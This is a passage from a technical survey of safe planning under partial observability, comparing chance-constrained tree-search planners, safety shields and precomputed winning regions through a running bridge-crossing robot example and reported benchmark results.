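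In the LightDark task, local prices reduced the share of runs over the cost limit from 10% to 2%, while the average return changed little, from 30.3 to 28.0. The search also used 63% of its simulations on the best first move, up from 49%. In a version of Tiger, the share of runs over the limit fell from 59% to 27%, but the return fell from −4.8 to −16.2. The original planner, CC-POMCP, had already kept its average cost within the limit in that task, so a designer who cares only about the average would prefer it. In the carbon storage simulation, where the limit was zero, local prices made no clear difference over ten runs.

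Each multiplier must converge separately, which can slow the search, and nodes deep in the tree receive few simulations. Stocco and colleagues also note that their planner, like CC-POMCP, has no safety guarantee if the search stops early.

### Dividing the risk among branches

Another way to keep replanning consistent is to give each branch the risk that the original plan assigned to it. To do this, a planner has to compute the risk of a policy from a belief. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\*: An Algorithm for Chance-Constrained POMDP's*, derived the calculation for hidden states. It has the same structure as the recursion in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, with beliefs in place of states:

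$$\mathrm{ER}(b) = r(b) + \big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_{o} p_o\, \mathrm{ER}(b_o)$$

Here $r(b)$ is the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state now. The planner obtains $b_o$ by removing the unsafe states from $b$, rescaling the rest, and updating the result for the policy's next action and the observation $o$. The probability of that observation, given that the agent is still safe, is $p_o$.

If the total risk must be at most $\Delta$, rearranging the recursion gives the most that one branch may use:

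$$\mathrm{ER}(b_o) \le \frac{1}{p_o}\left[\frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1-r(b)} - \sum_{o' \ne o} p_{o'}\,\mathrm{ER}(b_{o'})\right]$$

For the "cracked" branch of the bridge, this is $(0.01 - 0.002)/0.116$, or 0.069. That is almost seven times the limit for the whole run, because dividing by $p_o$ gives rare observations large budgets. Ho and colleagues' rule would leave this branch with 0.01. Consistent replanning alone therefore does not remove the odd behaviour, because the robot can follow its original plan and still cross after a warning.

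The RAO\* planner searches forward for the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. It uses a lower bound on future risk to prune branches that are certain to exceed their risk allowance. As Zhitnikov and Indelman point out, an action can pass this test and still break the chance constraint. Suppose the limit on the bridge is 0.019 and the lower bound on the risk after a "sound" report is zero, since the robot could detour. The "cracked" branch may then use up to $0.019/0.116 = 0.164$, so crossing there passes the test. If the robot also crosses after "sound", the total risk is 0.02, which exceeds the limit.

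The same lower bounds make it unsafe to stop RAO\* early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the risk limit is 2/3 and the search has not yet explored one of the reachable states. RAO\* counts that state as free of risk, so its current policy appears to have a risk of 1/4 when the actual risk is 3/4.

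Dividing a budget is also hard in principle. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) proved that finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard, even with two steps and a visible state. The proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Branches correspond to items, reward to value, and risk to weight. For a fixed number of steps, the paper gives an algorithm that gets within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in time polynomial in the problem's size and $1/\varepsilon$.

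Randomised plans avoid the knapsack difficulty. Chatterjee and colleagues use them in RAMCP, a version of POMCP that appeared in the Manhattan tests above. RAMCP defines failure as a return below a threshold $\tau$. Alongside the usual search tree, it keeps a second tree of histories that reached the threshold, with exact beliefs and probabilities. It counts all unexplored futures as failures, so its estimate $u$ of the lowest achievable risk is an upper bound. This estimate starts at 1 and falls as the search finds more successes.

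A linear program then chooses the action probabilities and assigns each observation branch its own risk limit, which RAMCP uses at the next step. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that after the first search, however short, the risk of the rest of the run is at most $\max(u, \Delta)$. If $u$ exceeds $\Delta$, the planner can report this before the agent moves.

For the bridge, one simulated detour would bring $u$ down to zero. Longer tasks are much harder, because to prove a risk of at most 0.01 the search must find successful histories with a total probability of 0.99. The tests used mazes with up to 67,584 states, and the examples with detailed results had risk limits of 0.3 and 0.41. Randomisation helped greatly at both limits. At 0.41, for example, the average return was 1,167, compared with 645 for the best deterministic choice. Chatterjee and colleagues identify the exact belief updates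 as the main obstacle to faster search, but replacing these updates with particles would weaken the guarantee.

### One run and the whole tree of futures

Some designers prefer to leave the planner unchanged and put a shield between it and the robot. The shield checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break the safety requirement. When the requirement allows no risk, a shield can stop every unsafe policy without interfering with any safe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proved that a shield cannot in general do both when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1, even if the agent can see the state.

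Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe action and an action that always leads to disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. Suppose the agent is in room 1 and proposes the disastrous action. If it would have acted safely in room 2, its overall risk is 0.5 and the shield should not interfere. If it would have taken the disastrous action there too, its risk is 1 and the shield must stop it in at least one room. The shield cannot distinguish these two agents because it observes only what happens in room 1.

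If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the disastrous action in room 2, which interferes with an agent that takes a risk only there. A shield with access to the agent's whole policy could avoid this, but an online planner has no finished policy.

An older approach, the δ-shield, checks each action without considering the rest of the tree. It blocks an action that would raise the lowest achievable probability of failure by more than a set factor. In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, the agent passes through three states. The last has an unavoidable failure probability of 0.1, and in each of the first two the agent may take an extra risk of 0.1. Either extra risk raises the lowest achievable probability from 0.1 to 0.19, so a shield that allows up to a doubling permits both. If the agent takes both, its total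 probability of failure is $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

The δ-shield gives no guarantee because it keeps no record of risks already taken. A version that allows a fixed increase per action has the same flaw. With an allowance of 0.01, it would let the robot cross all 100 bridges on the earlier route after "sound" reports, although the overall risk of a fall is 18%. The version with a factor can instead be too strict. If some option is completely safe, the lowest achievable probability is zero, and so is any multiple of it, so this version blocks every action with any risk.

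A local check can do better if it depends on the history. For visible states, *Vulcan* (2018) proves that suitable constraints on each history guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run. Heck and colleagues define two shields that keep a running total. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state $s$, and let $Q_{\min}(s,x)$ be the lowest achievable after the agent makes the choice $x$, which may be random. The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as

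$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,x_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \Delta - V_{\min}(s_0)$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$. The left side is the risk that the agent has added on this path. The calculation treats the agent as if it would act as safely as possible on every other path. This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but the risks from different paths can add up to more than $\Delta$.

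The pessimistic shield treats the agent as if it would act as dangerously as possible elsewhere. With $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ as the highest probabilities of failure, it allows a choice only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,x_k)\big) \;\ge\; V_{\max}(s_0) - \Delta$$

or if the choice is among the safest available. It guarantees the limit but can be very restrictive.

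A third kind, the saturated shield, also guarantees the limit, and allowing any additional policy would break that guarantee. In the coin example, one saturated shield permits the disastrous action only in room 1, and another permits it only in room 2. Heck and colleagues proved that saturated shields always exist.

The table applies these rules to the bridge with a compulsory inspection and a limit of 0.01. It treats the beliefs after the two reports as visible states.

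| Rule | Crossing after "sound" | Crossing after "cracked" | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive limit | Always | Never | 0.002 |
| Optimistic shield | Always | Up to 56% of the time | 0.012 |
| Pessimistic shield | Never | Up to 44% of the time | 0.008 |
| Saturated shield that allows every crossing after "sound" | Always | Up to 44% of the time | 0.010 |

The pessimistic shield blocks crossing after a "sound" report, when it is sensible, and permits some crossings after a "cracked" report, when they are foolish. The most dangerous policy has a risk of 0.02, so the robot must remove at least 0.01 on the path it is on. After a "sound" report, it can remove at most 0.002, by not crossing. After a "cracked" report, it can remove 0.01 by taking the detour five times in nine. The saturated shield also has to permit crossings after "cracked", since otherwise 0.008 of the limit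 would remain unused. Anyone who finds these crossings unacceptable needs a limit after every history, because a shield that fully uses a limit on the whole run will allow them.

No direct method exists for computing a saturated shield, so Heck and colleagues build toward one incrementally. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the agent's recorded choices. They add a choice to the permitted set if the most dangerous policy the enlarged set allows still meets the limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up risk budget that a more useful one would need later.

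The shield can also grow once in use, but only between runs. In the coin example, a shield that updated itself during a run could permit disaster in whichever room the agent landed in, 1 or 2. Each version of the shield would be safe by itself, but the overall risk would be 1.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields with three agents and three limits on the probability of failure in each of four models, the largest with about 87,000 states. The δ-shield with a fixed allowance exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In a battery management task with a limit of 0.01, it allowed every action, and the probability of failure stayed at 0.479. The shield built from recorded choices reduced that probability to 0.010 and allowed 79.2% of the agent's actions, slightly more than the 77.1% under a shield that permits no avoidable risk.

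The benefit was much larger with loose limits. For a reward-seeking drone on the largest model, the shield that permits no avoidable risk allowed 16.0% of actions. The constructed shield allowed 74.3% with a limit of 0.2, but the same 16.0% with a limit of 0.01. The pessimistic shield was also overly restrictive in these tests, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the δ-shield. Even the shield that grew between runs handled at least 700 checks per second, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

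### From visible states to beliefs

The impossibility result also applies to problems with hidden states, because a fully observed problem is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state. The same impossibility arises in the bridge example if the risk limit is 0.019. Crossing only after "sound" has a risk of 0.002 and crossing only after "cracked" has a risk of 0.018, so both policies meet the limit, but crossing regardless of the report has a risk of 0.02, which exceeds it.

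The constructions carry over only partly to partial observability. With a fixed number of steps and finite sets of actions and observations, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, and a shield can treat these as visible states, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The shields also need the lowest achievable risk from each belief, which no algorithm can even approximate in general when runs have no fixed end. They need exact beliefs too, because if none of the particles included a cracked bridge, every risk would be estimated as zero. Heck and colleagues' proofs and tests cover only visible states.

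*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) presents a safety filter that works on beliefs, for robots in continuous motion. Its probabilistic guarantee covers a finite period, whereas earlier filters of this kind limited the risk at each moment separately.

A designer who knows a reliable fallback could probably adapt Heck and colleagues' construction to use a proven upper bound on the fallback's risk instead of computing the lowest achievable risk. If the shield blocked an action, it would hand control to the fallback for the rest of the run. The check on the most dangerous permitted policy should still be valid, though the shield would be more restrictive. In the bridge example, the fallback is the detour, which has zero risk. In most problems, the designer would first have to prove a bound for every belief in which the fallback might take over.

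## Excluding risky actions while the tree is built

A shield acts after the search has chosen an action, so the search's value estimates may include rewards from actions that the shield will block. A planner avoids this by applying the safety test at every tree node where it picks an action. Two recent planners do this with different tests. ConstrainedZero uses a neural network to help estimate the probability that the rest of the run will fail. Probabilistically constrained tree search uses no network and limits the unsafe probability of each belief separately.

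### A network that predicts failure

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, start from BetaZero, the planner with learned networks mentioned in the first section, and add a chance constraint with limit $\Delta$. Their network receives a summary of the belief, usually the mean and standard deviation of each state variable, and has three outputs:

- the expected return from this belief onwards;
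- a probability for each action, which steers the search towards promising ones;
- the probability that the run will fail at some point from here on.

Training alternates between two stages. First, the planner runs many simulated episodes with the current network. At each step it records the belief, the search's preferences among the actions, the return from that step onwards, and a label $e$ that is 1 if the run fails at that step or later and 0 otherwise. Then the network trains on these records. For the failure output $p$, training minimises $-e\log p - (1-e)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest on average when $p$ equals the true frequency of failure. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for failure because the reward doesn't include one.

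The labels come from the planner's own episodes, so the output predicts how often that planner, not some other policy, will fail from a given belief.

### Passing the risk up the tree

During the search, each action at each belief has an estimated failure probability $F(b,a)$ next to its average return. When a simulation takes action $a$ at belief $b$, the planner computes the probability $p$ of an immediate failure from the belief itself. It gets the probability $p'$ of a later failure from the next node down, or from the network if the simulation has reached the edge of the tree. It combines them as

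$$p_{\text{total}} = p + w\,(1-p)\,p'$$

and moves the running average $F(b,a)$ towards the result. The weight $w$ is at most 1. Any value below 1 makes distant failures count for less, so $F$ then understates the probability that the chance constraint limits.

With $w = 1$, this formula looks like the recursion for execution risk in the previous section, but there the planner removes the unsafe states from the belief before it looks further ahead. Moss and colleagues instead assume that failing now and failing later are independent. If both depend on the same hidden fact, the formula can err in either direction. Suppose the robot has to cross the bridge and come back, and its belief doesn't change after the first crossing. The formula gives $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0396$, but the true risk is 0.02, because a bridge that holds once is sound. Now suppose exactly one of two bridges is cracked,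 each equally likely, and the robot crosses both. It is certain to fall, but the formula gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The error disappears if the belief is updated to reflect that the robot survived.

$F$ is also an average over everything the search tried further down, so exploratory actions distort it just as they distort returns.

### A threshold that moves

A simple rule would block every action with $F(b,a) > \Delta$. But at some beliefs every action may exceed the limit, and the search then has nothing to choose from. Moss and colleagues' search algorithm, Δ-MCTS, therefore gives each belief its own threshold $\Delta_b$, which starts at $\Delta$ and changes each time the planner updates an estimate:

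$$\Delta_b \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Delta_b + \eta\,(1-\Delta) & \text{if } F(b,a) > \Delta_b \\ \Delta_b - \eta\,\Delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The planner then clips $\Delta_b$ so that it lies between the lowest and highest $F$ among the actions tried at that belief. This guarantees that at least one action passes. Among the actions with $F(b,a) \le \max(\Delta, \Delta_b)$, the search takes the one with the highest

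$$\bar Q(b,a) + c\,P(b,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(b)}}{1+N(b,a)}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $P$ is the network's probability for the action, and $N$ counts visits.

The rule raises the threshold when an action looks riskier than expected, which seems backwards for a safety mechanism. Because the test uses the larger of $\Delta$ and $\Delta_b$, adaptation can relax the original limit but never tighten it.

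The step size $\eta$ determines how much the update relaxes the limit. On the bridge with $\Delta = 0.01$, crossing at once has $F = 0.02$. With $\eta = 0.02$, a single evaluation of crossing raises the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0298, and clipping lowers it to 0.02. Crossing is now allowed, so a search that stopped then could send the robot across at twice the permitted risk. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, the threshold rises only to 0.01001 and crossing stays blocked. Moss and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for their final results, after finding that larger steps gave higher returns but more failures.

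If the detour is closed and the inspection report is "cracked", crossing is the only action left and the clip sets the threshold to 0.155. The planner then crosses at a risk more than 15 times the limit. The algorithm does not report this, so a designer who wants an alarm has to add one.

### Results on three benchmarks

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on three tasks, with 100 runs each:

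- In their version of LightDark, the agent must stop within 1 of the origin. Stopping anywhere else is a failure.
- In the aircraft task, modelled on the collision avoidance system ACAS X, a failure means passing within 50 metres of the other aircraft's altitude when the two meet. The planner loses 1 point for its first alert and for each reversal of its advice.
- In the carbon storage task, any leak is a failure.

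Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that failed, then the average return.

| Planner | LightDark, limit 0.01 | Aircraft, limit 0.01 | Carbon storage, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Policy output alone, no search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |
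| Value output, one step ahead | 0.72; 28.00 | 0.16; −0.20 | 0.38; 4.27 |
| Failure output, one step ahead | 0.80; 0.05 | 0.00; −1.62 | 0.00; 0.00 |

The full planner's failure rate was at or below the limit on all three tasks. On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also ran BetaZero with penalties from 10 to 1,000, and ConstrainedZero with one setting did better than the entire trade-off curve those penalties produced. Needing only one setting is convenient for the designer, but the results are weaker evidence for the guarantee, since one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 4%.

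The fixed-threshold row is surprising because adaptation can only loosen the limit, yet removing it raised the failure rate on LightDark from 1% to 66%. Moss and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a fixed limit does not respond to feedback from the search. The way their implementation scores blocked actions probably also contributed. Each one scores zero, so when every action is blocked, they all tie and the planner chooses arbitrarily. It then trains on the resulting episodes. If so, much of the benefit of adaptation comes from the clip, which always leaves the least risky action available. A more informative comparison would have used a fixed limit and chosen the action with the lowest $F$ whenever every action was blocked.

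The policy output alone did almost as well as the full planner, and on LightDark the difference in return was within the noise. Most of the performance on these tasks therefore came from offline training, and online search added a modest gain. Moss and colleagues expect search to matter more in situations that training did not cover.

Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted failure probability led to failure in 80% of LightDark runs, the highest rate of any method tested. This is probably because the network predicts the risk of taking an action and then following the trained planner from the next step, but an agent that chooses every action this way never follows that planner.

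### What adaptation cannot correct

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the network's error is unknown where the real world differs from the simulator it was trained in. The network size needed to represent the failure probability exactly is also unknown, and a large network may be slow.

The objection applies mainly to hazards beyond the edge of the tree. Within the tree, the planner computes immediate failure probabilities from the belief, so it would detect the risk of stepping onto the bridge even with an untrained network. But it relies entirely on the network for a corridor that ends in a fall 100 steps later.

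The adaptive threshold helps only when the network overestimates risk. If the network wrongly gives every action a failure probability of 0.5, the threshold rises and the robot can still act. But if the network gives a dangerous action a probability of zero, the action passes, and the threshold can't correct the error because it adjusts only to estimates made during the search, not to actual failures.

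The convergence result behind the method doesn't fill this gap. Δ-MCTS takes its update from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical technique for keeping a stream of predictions at a chosen error rate. Leave the clip aside, and let $k$ be the number of updates, out of $n$, in which $F$ exceeded the threshold. The threshold has then moved by $\eta(k - n\Delta)$ in total. If it stays between 0 and 1, it follows that

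$$\left|\frac{k}{n} - \Delta\right| \le \frac{1}{\eta n}$$

In the long run, a share $\Delta$ of the updates will involve an estimate above the threshold. This result concerns the estimates in a search, and it would hold even if every estimate were wrong. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, the bound falls to 0.01 only after ten million updates at one belief. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the limit while planning with approximations may cause deviations from the target.

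Summarizing the belief can also lose information about a hazard. Suppose a robot is at either −1 or 1, with equal probability. This belief has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as does a standard normal distribution. If there is a pit between −0.5 and 0.5, the robot has no chance of being in it under the first belief and a 38% chance under the second. A network that receives only the mean and standard deviation must predict the same future risk for both.

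In the journal version of their paper (2025), Zhitnikov and Indelman add a criticism of the search itself. The estimates $F$ change as the tree grows, so an action that passed early on may turn out to be dangerous later. ConstrainedZero then stops choosing that action but doesn't remove the returns it has already contributed to the averages higher in the tree.

### Deleting an action after one unsafe belief

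Zhitnikov and Indelman's own planner removes those returns. It is a form of tree search with weighted particles at every node, and it uses the belief limit $\delta$ described earlier. Write $h_t^-$ for the history up to step $t$ without the latest observation. For a search $L$ steps deep, the constraint is

$$\Pr\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf 1\big[\Pr(s_t \in U \mid h_t^-) \le \delta\big]\;\mathbf 1\big[\Pr(s_t \in U \mid h_t) \le \delta\big] = 1\right) = 1$$

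where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The product is zero as soon as one factor is zero, so a single unsafe belief is enough to show that an action violates the constraint. A chance constraint doesn't have this property, because it weighs each bad branch by its probability, and the planner has to add up many branches before it can reject anything.

At each new node, a simulation goes like this:

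1. The planner picks an action and moves every particle according to it. This gives the predicted belief.
2. It draws an observation and reweights the particles to get the updated belief.
3. If either belief puts more than $\delta$ on unsafe states, the planner deletes the action with everything below it, corrects the averages above, and picks another action.
4. Otherwise it adds the new belief to the tree and continues with a rollout. The rollout chooses at random among actions that pass the same test one step ahead.

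The predicted belief needs its own check because the search samples only a few of the possible observations. The predicted unsafe probability is the average of the updated unsafe probabilities over all observations, including those not yet sampled. If it exceeds $\delta$, at least one updated probability must exceed $\delta$ too. For example, if the robot notices when it has fallen and the search has simulated 15 crossings of the uninspected bridge, there is a probability of $0.98^{15}$, or 74%, that all 15 end with the observation "still standing". Every updated belief then shows no risk, but the predicted belief shows the risk of 0.02 from the first simulated crossing.

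The limit applies from every node onwards, so the plan in the tree already accounts for the limits the robot will face when it searches again. Ho and colleagues' recursive budgets have the same advantage, but their search handles only discrete problems.

### Repairing the averages

An action can pass the test many times before an unsafe belief turns up. By then its returns have entered the average of every node above it. To take them out, the planner stores the sum of returns $S(h)$ at each node as well as the visit count $N(h)$. When it deletes action $a$, it sets

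$$N(h) \leftarrow N(h) - N(ha), \qquad S(h) \leftarrow S(h) - N(ha)\,Q(ha)$$

where $Q(ha)$ is the action's average return. The new value of the node is $S(h)/N(h)$. The planner then goes up the path to the root, and at each step subtracts the node's old contribution and adds the new one. It doesn't have to touch the rest of the tree.

On the bridge with $\delta = 0.01$, suppose the search has simulated 400 inspections, and 350 of the reports were "sound". After the "sound" reports, it crossed 300 times, always successfully, and took the detour 50 times, for a total of 3,300 and an average of 9.43. After the 50 "cracked" reports it always took the detour, because the planner deleted crossing there on the first try. Inspecting therefore appears to be worth $-1 + 3{,}600/400 = 8$. The next crossing after a "sound" report ends in a simulated fall. The updated belief is now entirely unsafe, so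 the planner deletes crossing after "sound" too. Only the 50 detours remain at that node, so its average drops to 6, and the value of inspecting drops to $-1 + 600/100 = 5$. Taking the detour immediately is worth 6, so the robot does that.

The repair reduces "sound" reports from 350 of 400 visits to 50 of 100, so they carry too little weight in the tree until further simulations restore the balance. This makes no difference here because both branches are now worth 6.

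### What the guarantee covers

Zhitnikov and Indelman call their method safe at any time because the user can stop the search at any point and every belief in the tree will satisfy the limit. This is a clear advantage over dual ascent, which guarantees nothing before it converges. But the guarantee covers only the beliefs sampled so far, and further search can exclude an action that was allowed earlier. In the bridge example, the probability that crossing after a "sound" report is still allowed is 80% after 100 sampled observations and 10% after 1,000. The robot will therefore usually inspect and cross after a short search but take the detour after a long one. A designer who wants the robot to keep crossing after "sound" reports would have to apply the limit to predicted beliefs only.

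Kong and Indelman's 2026 analysis assumes that every observation that can occur at a node has at least some minimum probability $\phi$, which suggests a way to make the guarantee firmer. Under this assumption, $n$ independent draws miss any particular observation with probability at most $(1-\phi)^n$. For the simulated fall after a "sound" report, about 3,050 draws reduce the probability of a miss to one in a thousand. That many draws is manageable for one node but not for a deep tree, where the number of nodes multiplies at every step.

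The guarantee also assumes the particle filter is exact. Zhitnikov and Indelman used 500 particles in their tests. After a "sound" report, there is a 32% chance that none of 500 independent particles includes the crack, so even a limit of zero would let the robot cross in about a third of cases.

The planner also needs bounded motion noise, because otherwise a long enough search deletes every action. In one of their tests, Zhitnikov and Indelman cut the noise off at five standard deviations, which removes outcomes with a total probability of about six in ten million. This is harmless for a well-built robot, but the guarantee doesn't cover a wheel that slips further than the model allows.

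Finally, some safe action must always exist, and the planner has to try it early. Zhitnikov and Indelman rely on the option of doing nothing, which a ground robot usually has but an aircraft doesn't.

### The convergence theorem

Safety in this sense doesn't depend on convergence, but the quality of the chosen action does. Zhitnikov and Indelman proved that a variant of the planner converges to the best value achievable under the constraint. The variant uses a power of the visit count in its exploration bonus, drops the rollouts, and always revisits the belief with the fewest visits. Rewards must be bounded, and the procedure that proposes new actions must have some chance of proposing one that is close to optimal. The probability of a given error after $n$ visits then falls at least as fast as

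$$C\,e^{-k n^{\alpha}}$$

for some positive constants $C$, $k$ and $\alpha$. The theorem doesn't supply their values, so a user can't work out how many simulations are enough.

The paper also argues that deletion is necessary when actions are continuous. If dangerous actions have a fixed chance of being proposed, an endless search without deletion will try infinitely many of them, which can permanently shift the averages. However, a good exploration rule visits bad actions less and less often, so their share of the average may still shrink to zero. In a finite search, they distort the averages either way.

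### Tests against dual ascent

Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their planner with CPFT-DPW, the dual-ascent planner for continuous problems. They gave both planners the same constraint by assigning CPFT-DPW a cost of 1 for every belief whose unsafe probability exceeded the limit, and allowing no cost. In the first two tests, the limit was zero.

Their Light Dark task is harsher than the versions above. The agent starts somewhere between 6 and 8 on a line and should stop within 0.75 of the origin. A pit surrounds the light at 2, and a cliff lies just beyond the goal. The starting belief is wider than the goal, so an agent that jumps straight for the goal may land in the pit or go over the cliff. With only 15 simulations per decision, the baseline crashed in 16 of 70 runs and the new planner in none.

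The new planner was safer but had a lower average return, −115 compared with −76 for the baseline. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. It also contradicts the abstract's claim that the new planner's actions are consistently better on return. But the reward contains no penalty for a crash, so the baseline's average does not account for the harm of its 16 crashes.

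In the Roomba task, a robot vacuum cleaner has to find its way out of a room without entering a forbidden rectangle. With 1,000 simulations per decision, neither planner entered the rectangle in 70 runs, but the baseline moved as far from it as possible and never reached the exit. The baseline's average return was −46,500, compared with −28,086 for the new planner. Zhitnikov and Indelman attribute the baseline's behavior to exploratory actions near the rectangle, whose cost counts against every plan that passes nearby.

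A limit of zero is also especially hard for dual ascent. No policy can go below that limit, so the penalty on violations can never decrease. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the two methods would compare under a looser limit.

### Unsafe particles and accumulated risk

If $\delta$ is above zero, a belief can pass the test while some of its particles are inside an obstacle. Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2023 formulation carried these particles forward. The newer planner can discard them before each action.

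This mattered in a third task, where a robot had to locate itself and a landmark while avoiding scattered tiny obstacles, with a risk limit of 0.2 at each belief. The version that kept the unsafe particles reached a belief at which it had deleted every action, including standing still, because a particle inside an obstacle stays there when the robot doesn't move. The version that discarded them kept going but collided in 18 of 50 runs (36%). This rate is almost twice the limit at each belief and equals the risk from two independent steps at the limit ($1 - 0.8^2$). When the obstacles filled the whole area, both versions had a collision rate of 40%.

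### PushBox and the cost of strictness

In PushBox, which resembles air hockey, a disc-shaped robot must knock a puck into a goal without either touching a forbidden area. Zhitnikov and Indelman arranged the obstacle so that avoiding it makes scoring much harder. The table gives their results for the version that keeps unsafe particles, with 1,500 simulations per decision and 20 runs per row.

| Highest unsafe probability allowed at each belief | Predicted beliefs checked? | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
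|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | Yes | 70% | 85% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 30% | 80% |
| 0.3 | No | 70% | 90% |
| 0 | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | No | 80% | 90% |

The check on predicted beliefs provides most of the safety. Without it, the robot collided in 80% of runs, even though the planner required every updated belief it sampled to have zero probability of being unsafe. Those beliefs covered too few of the possible observations.

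The safe rollouts were just as important for the task. When Zhitnikov and Indelman removed them at a limit of 0.3, the puck never reached the goal, and the robot still collided in 35% of runs.

At the strictest setting, a limit of zero, the robot had no collisions but never scored. Zhitnikov and Indelman want this outcome when a task has no acceptable solution, since they would rather have the robot give up than take a risk. But PushBox may have a policy that scores safely, and the planner may have deleted that policy's first action or run out of simulations before finding it. At a limit of 0.3, 30% of runs ended in a collision. The tests included no limits between zero and 0.3, the range where most practical requirements fall.

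## Computing in advance which actions are safe

In PushBox, the search with a limit of zero ended without showing whether a safe policy existed. For the almost-sure reach-avoid requirement with finitely many states, a program can determine this before the agent starts. It computes and stores the belief supports from which the agent can still succeed. At run time, a shield blocks every action that could lead out of the stored set. The check at each step is quick because the long computation happens offline.

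### Winning supports

A belief support is winning if some policy meets the almost-sure reach-avoid requirement from it. A winning region contains only winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains all of them.

As shown earlier, a policy that meets the requirement from one belief also meets it from every state in that belief's support, whatever the states' probabilities. Every subset of a winning support is therefore winning too. The agent can follow the same policy from the subset because the policy depends only on past actions and observations.

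A program therefore needs to store only the largest winning supports. It can't always merge them, because the union of two winning supports is sure to be winning only if the same policy wins from both. Suppose that exactly one of two bridges is cracked and there is no detour. If the robot knows which one is cracked, it wins by crossing the other. If it doesn't know and its inspections can be wrong, no policy wins.

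### Staying in the region and reaching the goal

To use a region $W$ as a shield, the agent must be able to stay inside it. Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if every support in it has at least one action after which the next support is also in $W$, whatever the agent observes. A region is productive if, using only actions of this kind, there is also a finite path from every support to one that consists entirely of goal states. The shield allows the actions

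$$\nu(B) = \{a : \text{every support that can follow } B \text{ after } a \text{ is in } W\}$$

A deadlock-free winning region is enough to avoid unsafe states, but it does not guarantee reaching the goal, because an agent can stay in a productive region without making progress. For example, a robot that could inspect the bridge any number of times might keep inspecting it forever.

Junges and colleagues rule this out by requiring the policy to be fair, meaning it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any support it visits infinitely often. Choosing at random among the allowed actions is fair, but always taking the action with the best average may not be. Sheng and colleagues omit this condition when they state that an agent in a productive region is guaranteed to meet the whole requirement. For a planner like POMCP, it is safer to assume only that the shield guarantees avoidance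 and keeps the goal reachable.

### Why checking every support is too slow

The direct method builds a graph with one node per support. It starts with all supports that contain no unsafe state, then repeatedly deletes those from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the remaining set or has no path to the goal, until no more can be deleted. The remaining supports form the maximal winning region.

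The difficulty is the size of the graph. Junges and colleagues assume that each state produces one fixed observation, which is no real restriction because a noisy reading can be made part of the state. All states in a support then look the same to the agent. If $n_z$ states share observation $z$, the number of supports is

$$\sum_z \left(2^{n_z} - 1\right)$$

so the largest group of identical-looking states matters far more than the total number of states. One of their benchmarks has 65 states and 4 observations, and another has 13,021 states and 8,584 observations. Both have about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ supports, which is $2^{58}$.

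Deciding whether a winning policy exists is easier when the agent can see everything except one fact that never changes, like the condition of the bridge. If that fact has only two possible values, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the fact can have any number of values. An algorithm then needs only polynomial memory but may still take exponential time, and the policy itself may be exponentially large.

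### Growing a region with a SAT solver

Junges and colleagues avoid building the graph by searching for simple policies. They start from a method in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015), which looks for a policy that depends only on the latest observation. This problem is NP-complete and remains so for any fixed amount of memory, according to the overview in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). It therefore suits a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

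The encoding uses three kinds of variables:

- $A_{z,a}$ is true if the policy may take action $a$ after observation $z$;
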